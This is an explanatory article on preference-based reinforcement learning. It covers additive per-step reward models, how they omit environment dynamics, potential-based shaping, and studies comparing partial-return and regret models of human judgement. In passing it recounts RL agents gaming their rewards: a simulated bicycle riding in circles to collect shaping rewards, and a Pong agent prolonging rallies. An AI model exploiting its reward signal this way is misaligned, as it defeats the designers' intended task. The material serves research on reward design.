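# Per-step additive reward models in preference learning and what they leave out about environment dynamics

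## What does a per-step additive reward model assume?

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a simulated robot or a game-playing program, from people's choices between pieces of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function that gives the agent a number at every step, and the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write that function. But a person who could not define a good backflip in joint angles can still watch two attempts and pick the better one. Preference-based methods gather many such choices, fit a reward function to them and use it to train the agent. The same approach, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is widely used to tune language models.

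Fitting a reward function to people's choices requires an assumption about how those choices depend on reward. The usual assumption is that every step of behaviour has a score, and that a person choosing between two segments of behaviour tends to prefer the one with the higher total. A per-step additive reward model applies this assumption by scoring each step separately and predicting the choice from the difference between the two totals.

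### A small task and its vocabulary

An agent starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid, with a goal in the top right corner. It moves one cell at a time, up, down, left or right, and stays where it is if it moves into the outer wall. Each move gives a reward of -1 until the agent reaches the goal, which ends the episode.

The cells are the *states* and the moves are the *actions*. The *dynamics*, or transition function, give the probability $T(s' \mid s, a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. On a dry floor a move always succeeds, so every probability is 0 or 1. On a slippery floor a move might succeed with probability 0.8 and otherwise leave the agent in place. A *policy* $\pi$ gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. The *reward* here is −1 for every move, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards up to the end of the episode.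 The shortest route takes four moves, so its return is −4.

Some tasks never end, so their rewards could add up without limit. Researchers therefore often multiply a reward that arrives $k$ steps later by $\gamma^k$, where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The grid task needs no discount because it ends by itself, but with $\gamma = 0.9$ the four-move route would have a return of about −3.44.

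The *value* $V^\pi(s)$ of a state is the return an agent can expect from there if it follows policy $\pi$, so it depends on the dynamics as well as the reward. Under the best policy, a cell two moves from the goal has a value of −2 on the dry floor. On the slippery floor, the reward is still −1 per attempt, but each successful move takes 1.25 attempts on average, so the same cell has a value of −2.5.

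The *advantage* of an action is the expected return from taking it and then following the policy, minus the value of the state. The advantage under the best policy, written $A^*(s,a)$, is zero for the best actions and negative for all others. On the dry floor, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0. Bumping into a wall has an advantage of −1 because it wastes one move. A step away from the goal has an advantage of −2 because it wastes one move and the agent needs another to undo it.

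### From choices to a reward function

Most later work follows the pattern set by Christiano, Leike and colleagues in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), which *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) still calls the standard framework. Christiano and colleagues took *segments*, which are short sequences of states and actions, from recordings of an agent. They showed a person two segments at a time as video clips of one to two seconds. Each clip covered 15 to 60 steps for simulated robots and 25 for Atari games. The person could choose either clip, call a tie, or answer "can't tell", and took three to five seconds on average to respond.

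The researchers stored each usable answer in a database alongside the pair of segments it compared, written here as $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$. They recorded the answer itself as a label, $\mu$, with all its weight on the preferred segment, or half on each for a tie. They discarded the "can't tell" answers. They did not assume that anyone could reset the environment to a chosen state, so the two segments usually began in different states, which they acknowledged makes a comparison harder to interpret.

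The *true reward* $r$ expresses what the person wants, and nobody observes it directly. The *learned reward* $\hat r$ is a neural network's estimate of it. Adding up the network's scores over a segment gives the segment's *partial return*, with nothing for what happens afterwards. The probability that the person prefers segment 1 is then

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \mathrm{logistic}\Big(\sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t) - \sum_t \hat r(s^2_t, a^2_t)\Big), \qquad \mathrm{logistic}(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

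This is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. If two clips have equal sums, each is preferred with probability one half, and a wide gap makes the preference nearly certain. Some versions, including the one in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026), add a temperature, a positive number that sets how sharply the probability responds to the gap. The rewards are summed without a discount, which Christiano and colleagues interpreted as assuming that the judge is indifferent to when things happen within a clip. They thought an explicit discount would have been just as reasonable.

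Training adjusts the network so that the observed choices become probable. The quantity to minimise is the cross-entropy loss, summed over the database $\mathcal D$:

$$\mathrm{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,\mu)\in\mathcal D} \Big[\mu(1)\log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + \mu(2)\log P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1)\Big].$$

For example, suppose the network scores the three steps of segment 1 as 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, and those of segment 2 as 0.3, −0.1 and 0.1. The sums are 1.1 and 0.3, and the difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that the person prefers segment 1 is logistic(0.8), or about 0.69. If the person chose segment 1, the loss on this pair is −log 0.69, or 0.37 in natural logarithms. If they chose segment 2, it is −log 0.31, or 1.17. A tie gives the average of the two, 0.77. If the person chose segment 1 and training then raises each of its scores by 0.1 and lowers each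 score in segment 2 by 0.1, the difference grows to 1.4, the probability rises to 0.80, and the loss falls to 0.22.

Christiano and colleagues adjusted the formula to allow for human error. They assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the better clip is. This changes the 0.69 to 0.67 and keeps any single mistaken label from dominating the loss.

Their system ran three processes alongside one another. In the first, the agent acted in the environment while a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted its policy towards higher predicted reward. The second drew pairs of segments from the agent's recent behaviour, favouring pairs on which several separately trained reward networks disagreed, and sent them to a person to compare. The third refitted those networks to the answers collected so far, and their averaged output supplied the rewards for the next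 stretch of training.

With 700 human labels per task, agents trained this way performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward across simulated robotics tasks. Results varied more on Atari games, with 5,500 human labels per game. Continuing to collect comparisons during training mattered. When the researchers collected them all at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept up the same rally indefinitely.

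### What the reward is a function of

Papers differ in what a step's reward can depend on. A reward on the state alone, $r(s)$, can favor a pendulum pointing upwards. A reward on the state-action pair, $r(s,a)$, can also penalize effort, such as the torque in a robot's joints. Christiano and colleagues removed the torque penalties from their robotics tasks because a person watching a video cannot see torque. A reward on the state, the action and the next state, $r(s,a,s')$, can also penalize the action's outcome. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) uses this last form, while most of the preference-learning systems described here score state-action pairs.

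The choice of form matters for the dynamics. Put a pit beside one cell of the grid, let falling in cost an extra 5, and suppose that a move along the edge ends in the pit with probability 0.2. Written on $(s,a,s')$, the reward for that move is −1 if the agent stays out and −6 if it falls. To write it on $(s,a)$ one has to average over the outcomes:

$$r(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, r(s,a,s') = 0.8 \times (-1) + 0.2 \times (-6) = -2.$$

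If the floor becomes more slippery and the probability of falling rises to 0.4, the averaged reward becomes −3, while the rewards on $(s,a,s')$ do not change. A reward on state-action pairs can therefore contain some information about the dynamics, but only for the next step.

### Why add the steps up?

Each label covers a whole segment, but a reinforcement learning algorithm normally works with a reward at every step. Treating a segment's score as the sum of its step scores lets the labels train a per-step reward. In the worked example, the slope of the loss is the same for all three steps of the chosen segment, so the label pushes their scores up equally and pushes each score in the other segment down by the same amount. A single comparison therefore cannot show which step led to the choice. Over many comparisons, the pushes roughly cancel for a kind of step that appears equally often in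 chosen and rejected segments, while the score of a kind that appears mostly in chosen segments keeps rising. How well this assigns credit to individual steps depends on how varied the segments are.

Once the reward model is trained, the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes the remaining work as labeling every transition with its predicted reward and then running any reinforcement learning algorithm. The same steps apply in offline learning, where the agent has only a fixed store of recordings and cannot try things out. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* describes this case: the learned function labels the stored transitions, and an off-the-shelf algorithm learns a policy from them.

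Addition also looks natural because a return is a sum of rewards. If a segment covers a whole undiscounted episode, its partial return is its return, so a judge who compares partial returns compares the quantity the agent will maximise. Short clips break this match, but they have practical advantages. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) point out in *SP3O* that short segments are easier to judge than long ones, and that many yes-or-no answers about short segments carry more information than a few about long segments of the same total length. Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues switched to clips and gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times the human effort. On the robotics tasks, they also found that single frames would have needed many more comparisons for the same result.

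### Reward inside the segment, one step at a time

The formula makes two assumptions about judgement that are separate from the logistic curve. One is that only reward inside the segment counts. Suppose one segment in the dry grid shows the agent walking two cells towards the goal, from four moves away to two, and another shows it walking the same two cells back. Each segment has a partial return of −2, so the predicted probability is exactly one half. The sum has no term for how good the starting and final positions are. Knox and colleagues drew a similar pair of segments and suspected that most readers would prefer the one that makes progress.

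Assmus and colleagues observe that most of the literature has nonetheless made this assumption. In their own model, the judge uses a bootstrapped return, which is the sum of the rewards before the segment's last step plus a rough estimate of what the agent would earn from that step onwards if it kept to the same policy. The other well-established alternative is the regret model of Knox and colleagues, in which people prefer the segment that departs less from optimal decisions. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) lists regret and partial return as the two mainstream preference models.

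Christiano and colleagues tried to make the assumption true through their written instructions to the contractors who judged the clips. For the robot clips, the instructions included the line "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." For the Atari games, they also told contractors that it did not matter how the agent had got into its situation or whether it had more lives left. How well people can follow such instructions is an empirical question. A *simulated teacher*, a program that labels pairs from a known reward, can follow them perfectly. The one Christiano and colleagues used for comparison always picked the clip with more true reward, so good results with it are not evidence that people judge this way.

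The other assumption is that each step can be scored alone. In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) explain that the network estimates the reward of each state-action pair independently of the others in the segment, and the preference formula just sums the estimates. They conclude that the reward function does not explicitly encode the outcomes of actions.

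Scoring each step separately can capture some preferences that seem to depend on the clip as a whole. For a task in which a robot arm had to reach a red dot, the contractors' instructions ranked a clip where the arm was near the dot for a while and far from it for a while below one where it stayed at a middling distance. A per-step penalty equal to the squared distance reproduces this ranking. Two steps at distance 1 give a total penalty of 2, while one step at distance 0 and one at distance 2 give a total of 4. Per-step scoring fails when the value of a step depends on something earlier that the state does not record, such as whether the agent picked up a key before it tried the door. Christiano and colleagues allowed for a little history. Their Atari reward network took the last four frames as input, and they suggested a recurrent network, which has a running memory, for environments where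 the agent cannot observe everything.

A model can drop either assumption and keep the other. The regret model still sums one number per state-action pair, but each number is an advantage, so it accounts for the future beyond the segment. Preference Transformer, one of the alternatives in the survey by Yu and colleagues, multiplies each step's score by a weight computed from the entire segment, but still doesn't account for what comes after the segment ends.

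## In what sense does adding up step rewards leave out the dynamics?

A reward function does not have to contain the dynamics. The standard description of a task lists the reward and the transition function separately, and the agent combines them as it learns. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, write the combination as a Bellman equation. It gives $Q^\pi(s,a)$, the return an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$ from then on:

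$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma V^\pi(s')\,\big].$$

The reward measures the value of the step itself, the transition probabilities describe where the step may lead, and $V^\pi(s')$ is the expected return from the next state onward. The agent doesn't need a formula for the probabilities because it samples from them every time it acts. On the slippery grid floor, it learns from experience that the cells have lower values, although the reward stays the same.

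This separation lets the designer keep the reward when the environment changes and have the agent relearn the rest. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested the idea with rewards learned from an expert's demonstrations. In one task, a point had to get around a wall to reach a goal in a small maze. The way around was on the left during training and on the right during testing. When the reward network scored states alone, new agents trained on the learned reward found the new route. When it scored state-action pairs, the learned reward favoured the old path, which the wall now blocked.

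In another task, they learned a reward from a four-legged robot running forwards, then shrank and disabled two of its legs. With the state-only reward, the robot learned to turn round and crawl on its hind legs. It scored 130, against 316 for a robot trained on the true reward. With the alternatives, it did not move forward at all. These experiments did not involve human comparisons, so they are evidence about the form a reward should take, not about how people judge.

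Leaving the dynamics out of the reward is therefore often an advantage. But this defence assumes that the learned scores are the true reward, and that the true reward can be written down step by step. Four objections to the additive model challenge these assumptions, with varying success.

### The score stops at the end of the segment

Knox and colleagues describe two clips of a car moving fast near a brick wall. In the first, the car heads for the wall, and the clip ends just before a bad crash. In the second, the car is heading for a crash but escapes with a scrape. The scrape lowers the second clip's partial return, while the crash falls outside the first clip, so the first clip has the higher partial return even though its car is about to crash.

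Suppose the scrape has a reward of −1, the crash −50, and everything else 0. Suppose also that the first car could have steered away at the start of its clip but no longer can at the end, and that the second car could not have avoided the scrape.

| Clip | Partial return | Value at start | Value at end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads for the wall | 0 | 0 | −50 | 50 |
| Escapes with a scrape | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

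The additive model predicts that a person prefers the first clip with probability logistic(1), or 0.73. But the second clip is much better by regret, which is the value at a clip's start minus the sum of its partial return and the value at its end.

If people did compare partial returns, leaving out the dynamics would do no harm. The network would learn from their choices that driving towards a wall carries no penalty in itself and that a scrape carries a small one. From other clips that show crashes, it would learn that a crash carries a large penalty. The agent would then discover by trial and error that driving towards the wall leads to a crash, as the Bellman equation describes.

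If the judge prefers the escape, the model can fit that choice only by scoring the steps in the two clips. Training therefore raises the score for scraping the wall and lowers the score for driving towards it, so neither score is the true reward. The strength of this objection depends on how people actually compare clips.

Christiano and colleagues tried to prevent the problem even in an extreme case. They told contractors that if an Atari clip began after the agent had already died, they should treat it as average play, neither good nor bad. A contractor who follows that rule ignores how bad the agent's situation is and scores only what happens in the clip.

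### The training dynamics end up inside the score

As the pit example showed, a reward on state-action pairs averages over the possible next states, so it can still reflect an environment's old dynamics after they have changed.

Suppose that crossing a rickety bridge pays 10 if the bridge holds, which happens with probability 0.9, and costs 100 if it collapses. The right score for the pair "at the bridge, cross" is

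$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times (-100) = -1.$$

An agent that can stay where it is for a reward of 0 should not cross. Now engineers repair the bridge, and it holds with probability 0.99. The right score becomes

$$0.99 \times 10 + 0.01 \times (-100) = 8.9,$$

and the agent should cross. But a reward network that learned the old score still gives −1. More experience does not correct it. The agent can cross safely a thousand times and receive −1 each time, because the outcome is not an input to the score.

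The objection doesn't apply if the environment never changes, because the Bellman equation uses only the average reward of each action. It also doesn't apply if the reward depends on the outcome. A reward on $(s,a,s')$ remains correct after the repair, as does a reward on states that gives 10 for reaching the far bank and −100 for landing in the river.

Skalse and colleagues point out that the choice between these forms usually matters little to someone writing down a task, because they can add states that record the outcome. A system that learns from recordings may not have such states. Scoring states alone can also reduce performance. When Fu and colleagues ran their method on a simulated running cheetah without changing the environment, the state-only version scored 892 and the state-action version scored 1,840.

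A state-action network trained on human comparisons may not even learn the right average for the old bridge. Each clip shows one crossing with one outcome. A judge who goes by partial return will almost always prefer a safe crossing to standing still, and standing still to a collapse, so crossing wins about 90% of its comparisons with standing still. The network fits this best by scoring crossing about 2.2 (the natural logarithm of 0.9/0.1) higher than standing still. An agent trained on that score will cross the bridge even though crossing loses 1 on average. Knox and colleagues similarly note that the partial return model can favour a bad decision with a lucky outcome, such as buying a lottery ticket.

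Making the next state an input is not always enough either, because the data may fix only the average. Write $x$ for the reward when the bridge holds and $y$ for the reward when it collapses. If the data reveal only that $0.9x + 0.1y = -1$, many pairs fit equally well:

| Reward if it holds | Reward if it collapses | Average on the old bridge | Average on the repaired bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −100 | −1 | 8.9 |
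| 1 | −19 | −1 | 0.8 |
| −11 | 89 | −1 | −10 |

Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this. If a state-action pair's transition probabilities differ between training and deployment, its average reward over next states can be correct in training and take any value in deployment. A single reward function can do this for all such pairs at once, with any chosen value for each. This is possible because, for each pair, the two different probability distributions give two independent linear equations, which always have a solution.

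The result applies whenever the data depend on the reward only through $Q$-values. This includes an expert's choice of actions and preferences based on regret, since advantages are differences between $Q$-values and state values. Comparisons of partial returns can reveal more about the reward, because clips of the bridge holding and clips of it collapsing give separate information about $x$ and $y$. A network that takes only the state and the action as input discards that information.

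### The loss does not link one step to the next

Shuffling the state-action pairs in any training segment doesn't change the score the network gives each pair, so the sum and the loss stay the same. Because the training objective doesn't depend on the order of the steps, the network can fit every label perfectly without learning how one step leads to the next.

Metcalf and colleagues argue that this makes it harder for the network to relate actions to the value of their outcomes. They think people's own reward functions are probably about outcomes, and they expect a network that encodes the dynamics to generalise better across actions with similar results.

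Suppose a robot can open a door by pushing it with its gripper or its elbow. If the labelled clips show only the gripper, the network learns a high score for that action. Pushing with the elbow also opens the door, but it involves quite different joint angles as inputs, and the preference loss doesn't train the network to score the two actions alike. A network that had learned where each action leads could give the elbow push a high score too.

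The additive formula does not need to include the dynamics, because the true reward of each step may be well defined without reference to its neighbours, and the network could learn it with enough labels for every kind of step. With few labels, leaving out the dynamics is a serious concern because the network may generalise poorly. In the experiments by Metcalf and colleagues, each comparison used two 50-step segments, so 50 comparisons covered at most 5,000 steps. The agent took 9,000 steps in its initial exploration phase alone. Standard preference learning does not use unlabelled steps to train the reward network, but Metcalf and colleagues use them by also training the network to predict the next state.

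This objection is in some tension with the bridge example, because the score contained too much information about the training dynamics at the bridge and too little for the door. A network that relies on the dynamics to generalise may also produce scores that depend more on its training environment.

### The order of the steps does not count

Shuffling the steps of a segment does not change their undiscounted sum, so the sum also cannot represent a preference for one order over another. Suppose a cleaning robot can reach both a table and the floor from one spot. In one clip it wipes the table, which knocks crumbs onto the floor, and then sweeps them up. In the other it sweeps first and wipes second, and the crumbs stay on the floor. If the state records only the robot's position, both clips contain the same two state-action pairs. Their sums are then equal whatever scores the network assigns,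 so the predicted preference is always one half.

The problem goes away if the state also records crumbs. The clip of the robot sweeping a floor with crumbs on it and the clip of it sweeping a clean floor then contain different state-action pairs, so the network can score them differently.

Discounting is a poor substitute for a better state representation. Suppose wiping scores $w$, sweeping scores $u$, and the discount factor is 0.9. Wiping first gives $w + 0.9u$ and sweeping first gives $u + 0.9w$, so wiping first scores higher by $0.1(w - u)$. The model therefore gives the right order a higher total only if it scores wiping above sweeping everywhere, including in rooms where the table is already clean.

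If the designer cannot add the missing information to the state, the objection holds. The reward then depends on history, so the designer needs a model that takes the whole segment as input.

### How a sum of steps can carry information about the future

A sum of step scores can already include the value of the segment's last state, so the preference formula doesn't need the extra term that the car example seems to require.

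Take a segment that passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n$, and let $V$ be any function of the state. Score each step by how much $V$ changes, and add up the scores:

$$\begin{aligned}\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\big[V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\big] &= \big[V(s_1) - V(s_0)\big] + \big[V(s_2) - V(s_1)\big] + \dots + \big[V(s_n) - V(s_{n-1})\big] \\ &= V(s_n) - V(s_0).\end{aligned}$$

Each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes, leaving only the first and last values.

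On the dry grid floor, an agent that walks from four moves away from the goal to two moves away passes through states with values of −4, −3 and −2. Each step raises the value by 1, so the changes add up to 2, the end value minus the start value. Adding each change to the reward of −1 gives a score of 0 for each step towards the goal and −2 for each step back. The two segments now total 0 and −4, and the same logistic formula gives a probability of 0.98 that the segment towards the goal is preferred, compared with 0.5 under the true reward.

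These new step scores are the advantages under the best policy. Knox and colleagues use the same cancellation to show that, with deterministic transitions, a segment's regret depends only on its partial return and the values of its start and end states. The regrets in the car table can therefore be computed from its other columns.

With a discount factor, the change in value becomes $\gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$. If step $t$ is also weighted by $\gamma^t$, the sum telescopes to $\gamma^n V(s_n) - V(s_0)$. The usual preference formula omits these weights, so each intermediate state contributes a leftover term, $-(1-\gamma)V(s_t)$. Christiano and colleagues trained their simulated robots with $\gamma = 0.995$, which makes this term half a percent of each intermediate value.

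### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied terms of this kind for reward shaping, the common practice of adding extra rewards to speed up learning. An agent can learn to collect these extra rewards and neglect the task. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, retells the case of a simulated bicycle that earned rewards for progress towards a goal and learned to ride in circles to collect them.

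Ng and colleagues showed how to avoid this. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, which they call a potential, and add the following term to each step's reward:

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

In a task that never ends, with $\gamma$ below 1 and a bounded potential, the discounted sum of the added terms is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return from a given start therefore shifts by the same amount, so the optimal policies don't change. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) emphasises that this holds for any transition dynamics.

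A loop can still contain positive extra rewards. If the potential is −10 everywhere and $\gamma$ is 0.9, every step earns an extra 1, and the discounted total is 10 whether or not the agent circles. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that potential-based shaping guarantees that no policy can raise its shaped return by looping. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the reward and the dynamics, no other kind of added term is sure to preserve the best policies, apart from trivial changes such as adding a constant in a task that never ends.

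If an episode ends after $n$ steps, the sum keeps the term $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)$, which can reward the agent for finishing in one place rather than another. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore requires the potential to be zero in every terminal state. The grid meets this condition because the value of the goal is 0.

Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a learner with potential-based shaping rewards makes the same updates as a learner that doesn't receive them but has the potential added to its initial $Q$-values.

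In preference learning, an additive model can therefore fit a judge who cares about progress by learning $r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$ in place of $r$. If the fit is exact, the learned scores give the same optimal policies as $r$ in the training environment. But on the grid these scores are advantages, which contain values that depend on the dynamics.

Whether this matters after the environment changes depends on the inputs to the score. Suppose the agent is in the centre cell of the grid, and someone builds walls along the top and right sides of that cell. The agent now has to step down and go round, which takes four moves. A network that learned the old advantages from state-action pairs still gives 0 for trying to move up, since that used to be progress. The agent can push against the wall forever and score 0 each time, while the detour starts with a step that scores −2, so its best policy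 under the learned reward is to stay and push.

If the score also takes the next state as an input, pushing against the wall earns $-1 + V(s) - V(s) = -1$ every time, because the agent has not moved. The agent loses 2 over the whole detour, so it sets off, even though the values in the score are out of date. The added terms still have the form that Ng and colleagues described, whereas in the state-action version they do not, because the network has replaced the actual next state with the one the old dynamics would have produced.

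Fu and colleagues gave this as the reason state-action rewards can fail to transfer, and they observed the failure in small random environments with 16 states and four actions. Their state-only network recovered the true reward, but their state-action network learned a shaped advantage function. After they changed the transition probabilities, an agent trained on that function did only slightly better than one that acted at random.

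## What do people judge when they compare two pieces of behaviour?

The additive model assumes that a judge counts only the reward inside each segment. Knox and colleagues tested that assumption on people who had learned a simple driving task. They compared it with the regret model, in which people judge how far each segment falls short of the best possible decisions.

### The regret model

In a task with deterministic transitions, the regret of a segment $\sigma$ that starts in state $s_0$ and ends in state $s_n$ is

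$$\mathrm{regret}_d(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \Big[\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t + V^*(s_n)\Big].$$

The first term is the most reward the agent could have earned from the start of the segment. The bracket is the reward it collected during the segment plus the most it can still earn afterwards. The difference is the reward the agent lost through its choices, so regret is 0 for an optimal segment and positive for any other.

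On the three-by-three grid, where both walks have a partial return of −2, the walk towards the goal has a regret of −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0 and the walk back has a regret of −2 − (−2 − 4) = 4. The model puts regret into the usual logistic formula,

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \mathrm{logistic}\big(\mathrm{regret}(\sigma^2) - \mathrm{regret}(\sigma^1)\big),$$

which again gives the walk towards the goal a probability of 0.98.

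This formula can reward luck when transitions are random. Crossing the rickety bridge loses 1 on average, while staying put costs nothing. Suppose the episode ends after a crossing. If the bridge holds and the crossing pays 10, the formula gives a regret of 0 − 10 = −10, which makes a bad decision look better than the best one. Knox and colleagues correct for this by adding the amount by which each outcome beat its expected value, $[r_t + V^*(s_{t+1})] - Q^*(s_t,a_t)$. The outcome then cancels, which leaves the general form:

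$$\mathrm{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big] = -\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} A^*(s_t,a_t).$$

The regret of crossing is now 1 whether or not the bridge holds, and the regret of staying put is 0. The two forms agree whenever transitions are deterministic.

The general form assumes that people can recognise optimal behaviour and that they prefer a good decision to a lucky result. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and on how the researcher asks. They suggest keeping the deterministic form for people who judge outcomes, even in a random environment, because it counts luck as well as the start and end values.

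Regret and partial return give the same predictions in one special case, when transitions are deterministic and both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the episode. The dispute is therefore mainly about clips cut from the middle of an episode, the kind preference learning usually uses.

### The delivery study

The participants judged a delivery van's driving on a ten-by-ten grid. The van received a reward of +50 for reaching the destination and −50 for hitting a sheep, and either one ended the episode. Each move had a reward of −1 on ordinary road and −2 on brick. Some cells also held a roadblock, which subtracted 1 from the reward, or a coin, which added 1. Coins stayed in place, but they could at best cancel the penalty for the road surface, so the van could not gain reward by driving in circles. The researchers designed the task so that bad driving was easy to spot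 but the best route was hard to work out from most cells.

The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The instructions gave the rewards in dollars and described the goal as making the most money. Participants drove the van on practice maps that each introduced one or two rules, then played two episodes on the real map. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move segments, choosing left, right, "same" or "can't tell".

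The researchers excluded 58 of the 143 participants for low scores on a comprehension test. They excluded another 35 who had at least once preferred a segment in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it did not. The remaining 50 people supplied 1,812 preferences.

Because the researchers had set the rewards, they could calculate the partial return and regret of every segment and see which predicted the choices better. They fitted a scale factor for the rewards on nine tenths of the data and measured the loss on the other tenth, repeating this until every tenth had been used for testing.

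| Preference model | Mean test loss |
|---|---|
| Always predicts 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |
| Start value, partial return and end value, with fitted weights | 0.55 |

The regret model's loss was 0.12 lower than chance, and the partial return model's was 0.07 lower. Neither model predicted individual choices well. The regret model's loss of 0.57 is what a model would get by giving every choice people actually made a probability of about 0.56, and the partial return model's loss of 0.62 corresponds to a probability of 0.54. Allowing for a fixed share of random answers, as Christiano and colleagues did, made no difference to either model.

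The last row of the table shows how the regret model differed from participants' judgments. With partial return given a weight of 1, the fitted weights were 0.94 for the end value and −0.53 for the start value. Under the regret model they would be 1 and −1, and under the partial return model both would be 0. Participants gave nearly full weight to where the van ended up but only partly allowed for where it had started, so a van got some credit for starting in a good position, which had nothing to do with how it was driven.

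Knox and colleagues also ran a test that did not depend on the logistic formula or on any exact set of weights. They took pairs whose partial returns differed by the same amount, so partial return could not explain why people chose the first segment in some pairs and the second in others. For differences of 1 and 2, the two for which they had enough data, the choices correlated with the change in state value from the start of a segment to its end, with a rank correlation of about 0.3. This is the most direct evidence in the study that people looked beyond the reward inside the segment.

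### How many labels each model needed

Learning a reward with the regret model is harder than with partial return, because regret depends on the best values, which change whenever the learned reward changes. Solving the whole task again after every update would be slow, so Knox and colleagues prepared a set of policies in advance and calculated how often each one would meet each kind of reward from each cell. If a policy makes three moves on ordinary road and then reaches the destination, its value is 3 × (−1) + 50 = 47, and a different learned reward changes only the −1 and the 50. They estimated the best value as the highest value among these policies. For the delivery map, they built the set from 70 reward functions and left out any policy that was optimal for the true reward.

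The researchers split the human labels at random into equal parts and learned a reward from each part. They scored the resulting policies on a scale where random driving gets 0 and the best driving gets 1, and counted anything above 0.9 as near-optimal. With about 181 or more labels, the regret model and the partial return model both always produced near-optimal policies. With roughly 18 to 91 labels, the regret model did so more often. The learned rewards also carried over to 100 other maps with the same reward rules. The two models performed similarly there at some data sizes, but with about 91 or 362 labels the partial return model failed to reach near-optimal driving roughly twice as often.

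The partial return model needed more labels to do this well. After a first round of 1,437 labels, regret scored 0.999 and partial return scored −12.7, far below random driving. The researchers then collected a second round specifically to help partial return, including pairs in which one segment ended sooner than the other. Without such pairs, the additive model has an identifiability problem because the labels cannot determine whether an extra move costs or earns money.

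These results are weaker evidence about human judgement than the prediction tests, because the regret method also did better in simulations where each method's model exactly matched the simulated teacher it learned from. On 100 random maps with 30 labels each, the regret method produced near-optimal driving on 83 maps and the partial return method on 73. The regret method also has information that the partial return method lacks, because its stored policies already reflect how the map works, so it could need fewer human labels even if people did not judge by regret.

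### How far the delivery results reach

The participants knew the true reward, which made the test possible but also unusual. They had heard that the goal was to make as much money as possible over a whole trip, which encourages people to think about the rest of the trip, whereas someone comparing two backflips has no such total in mind.

The exclusions may also have improved the regret model's results. The model assumes that people can recognise good driving, and the participants who remained after nearly two thirds were excluded were probably better at this than average. But the map made the best route hard to find, so even they could not have met that assumption fully. In many domains, judges will know much less than these participants did about what the agent should do.

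Knox and colleagues deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagree. This made the comparison more sensitive, but the gap in loss might differ for ordinary clips. Since every move on the map had only one possible outcome, the study could not show whether people judge decisions or results. It gives stronger evidence that people care about where a segment starts and ends than that they compare it with optimal behaviour.

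### Changing how people judge

A designer can change the preference model to fit how people judge, or try to get people to judge as the model assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried the second approach in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using partial return, regret and a third model they call change in expected return. The third model is the deterministic form of regret with its sign reversed, so it differs from regret only when transitions are random.

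Their control groups, which received no such influence, provide a further test of the delivery results. In all four control groups on deterministic tasks, picking the segment with less regret matched people's choices more often than picking the one with the higher partial return. One group judged a spaceship on a grid of asteroid fields and gold nuggets, with different rewards from the delivery task, so the result was not limited to one map. However, the two studies share authors, and both used small grids with rewards participants had learned.

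In one experiment, the researchers showed people each segment's partial return or regret next to it, without telling them to use the number. Calculating that number requires knowing the true reward, so the experiment was only a proof of concept.

In another experiment, they taught people to calculate one of the two quantities. The partial return group learned to calculate the "score so far". The regret group learned to calculate the "biggest possible final score", which is the partial return plus the end value. This was enough to compare regret because both segments in a pair began in the same state, so the start value cancelled out. Both groups practised on example pairs with feedback, then judged 50 pairs without it. A follow-up taught people on the delivery task and then had them judge pairs from the spaceship task.

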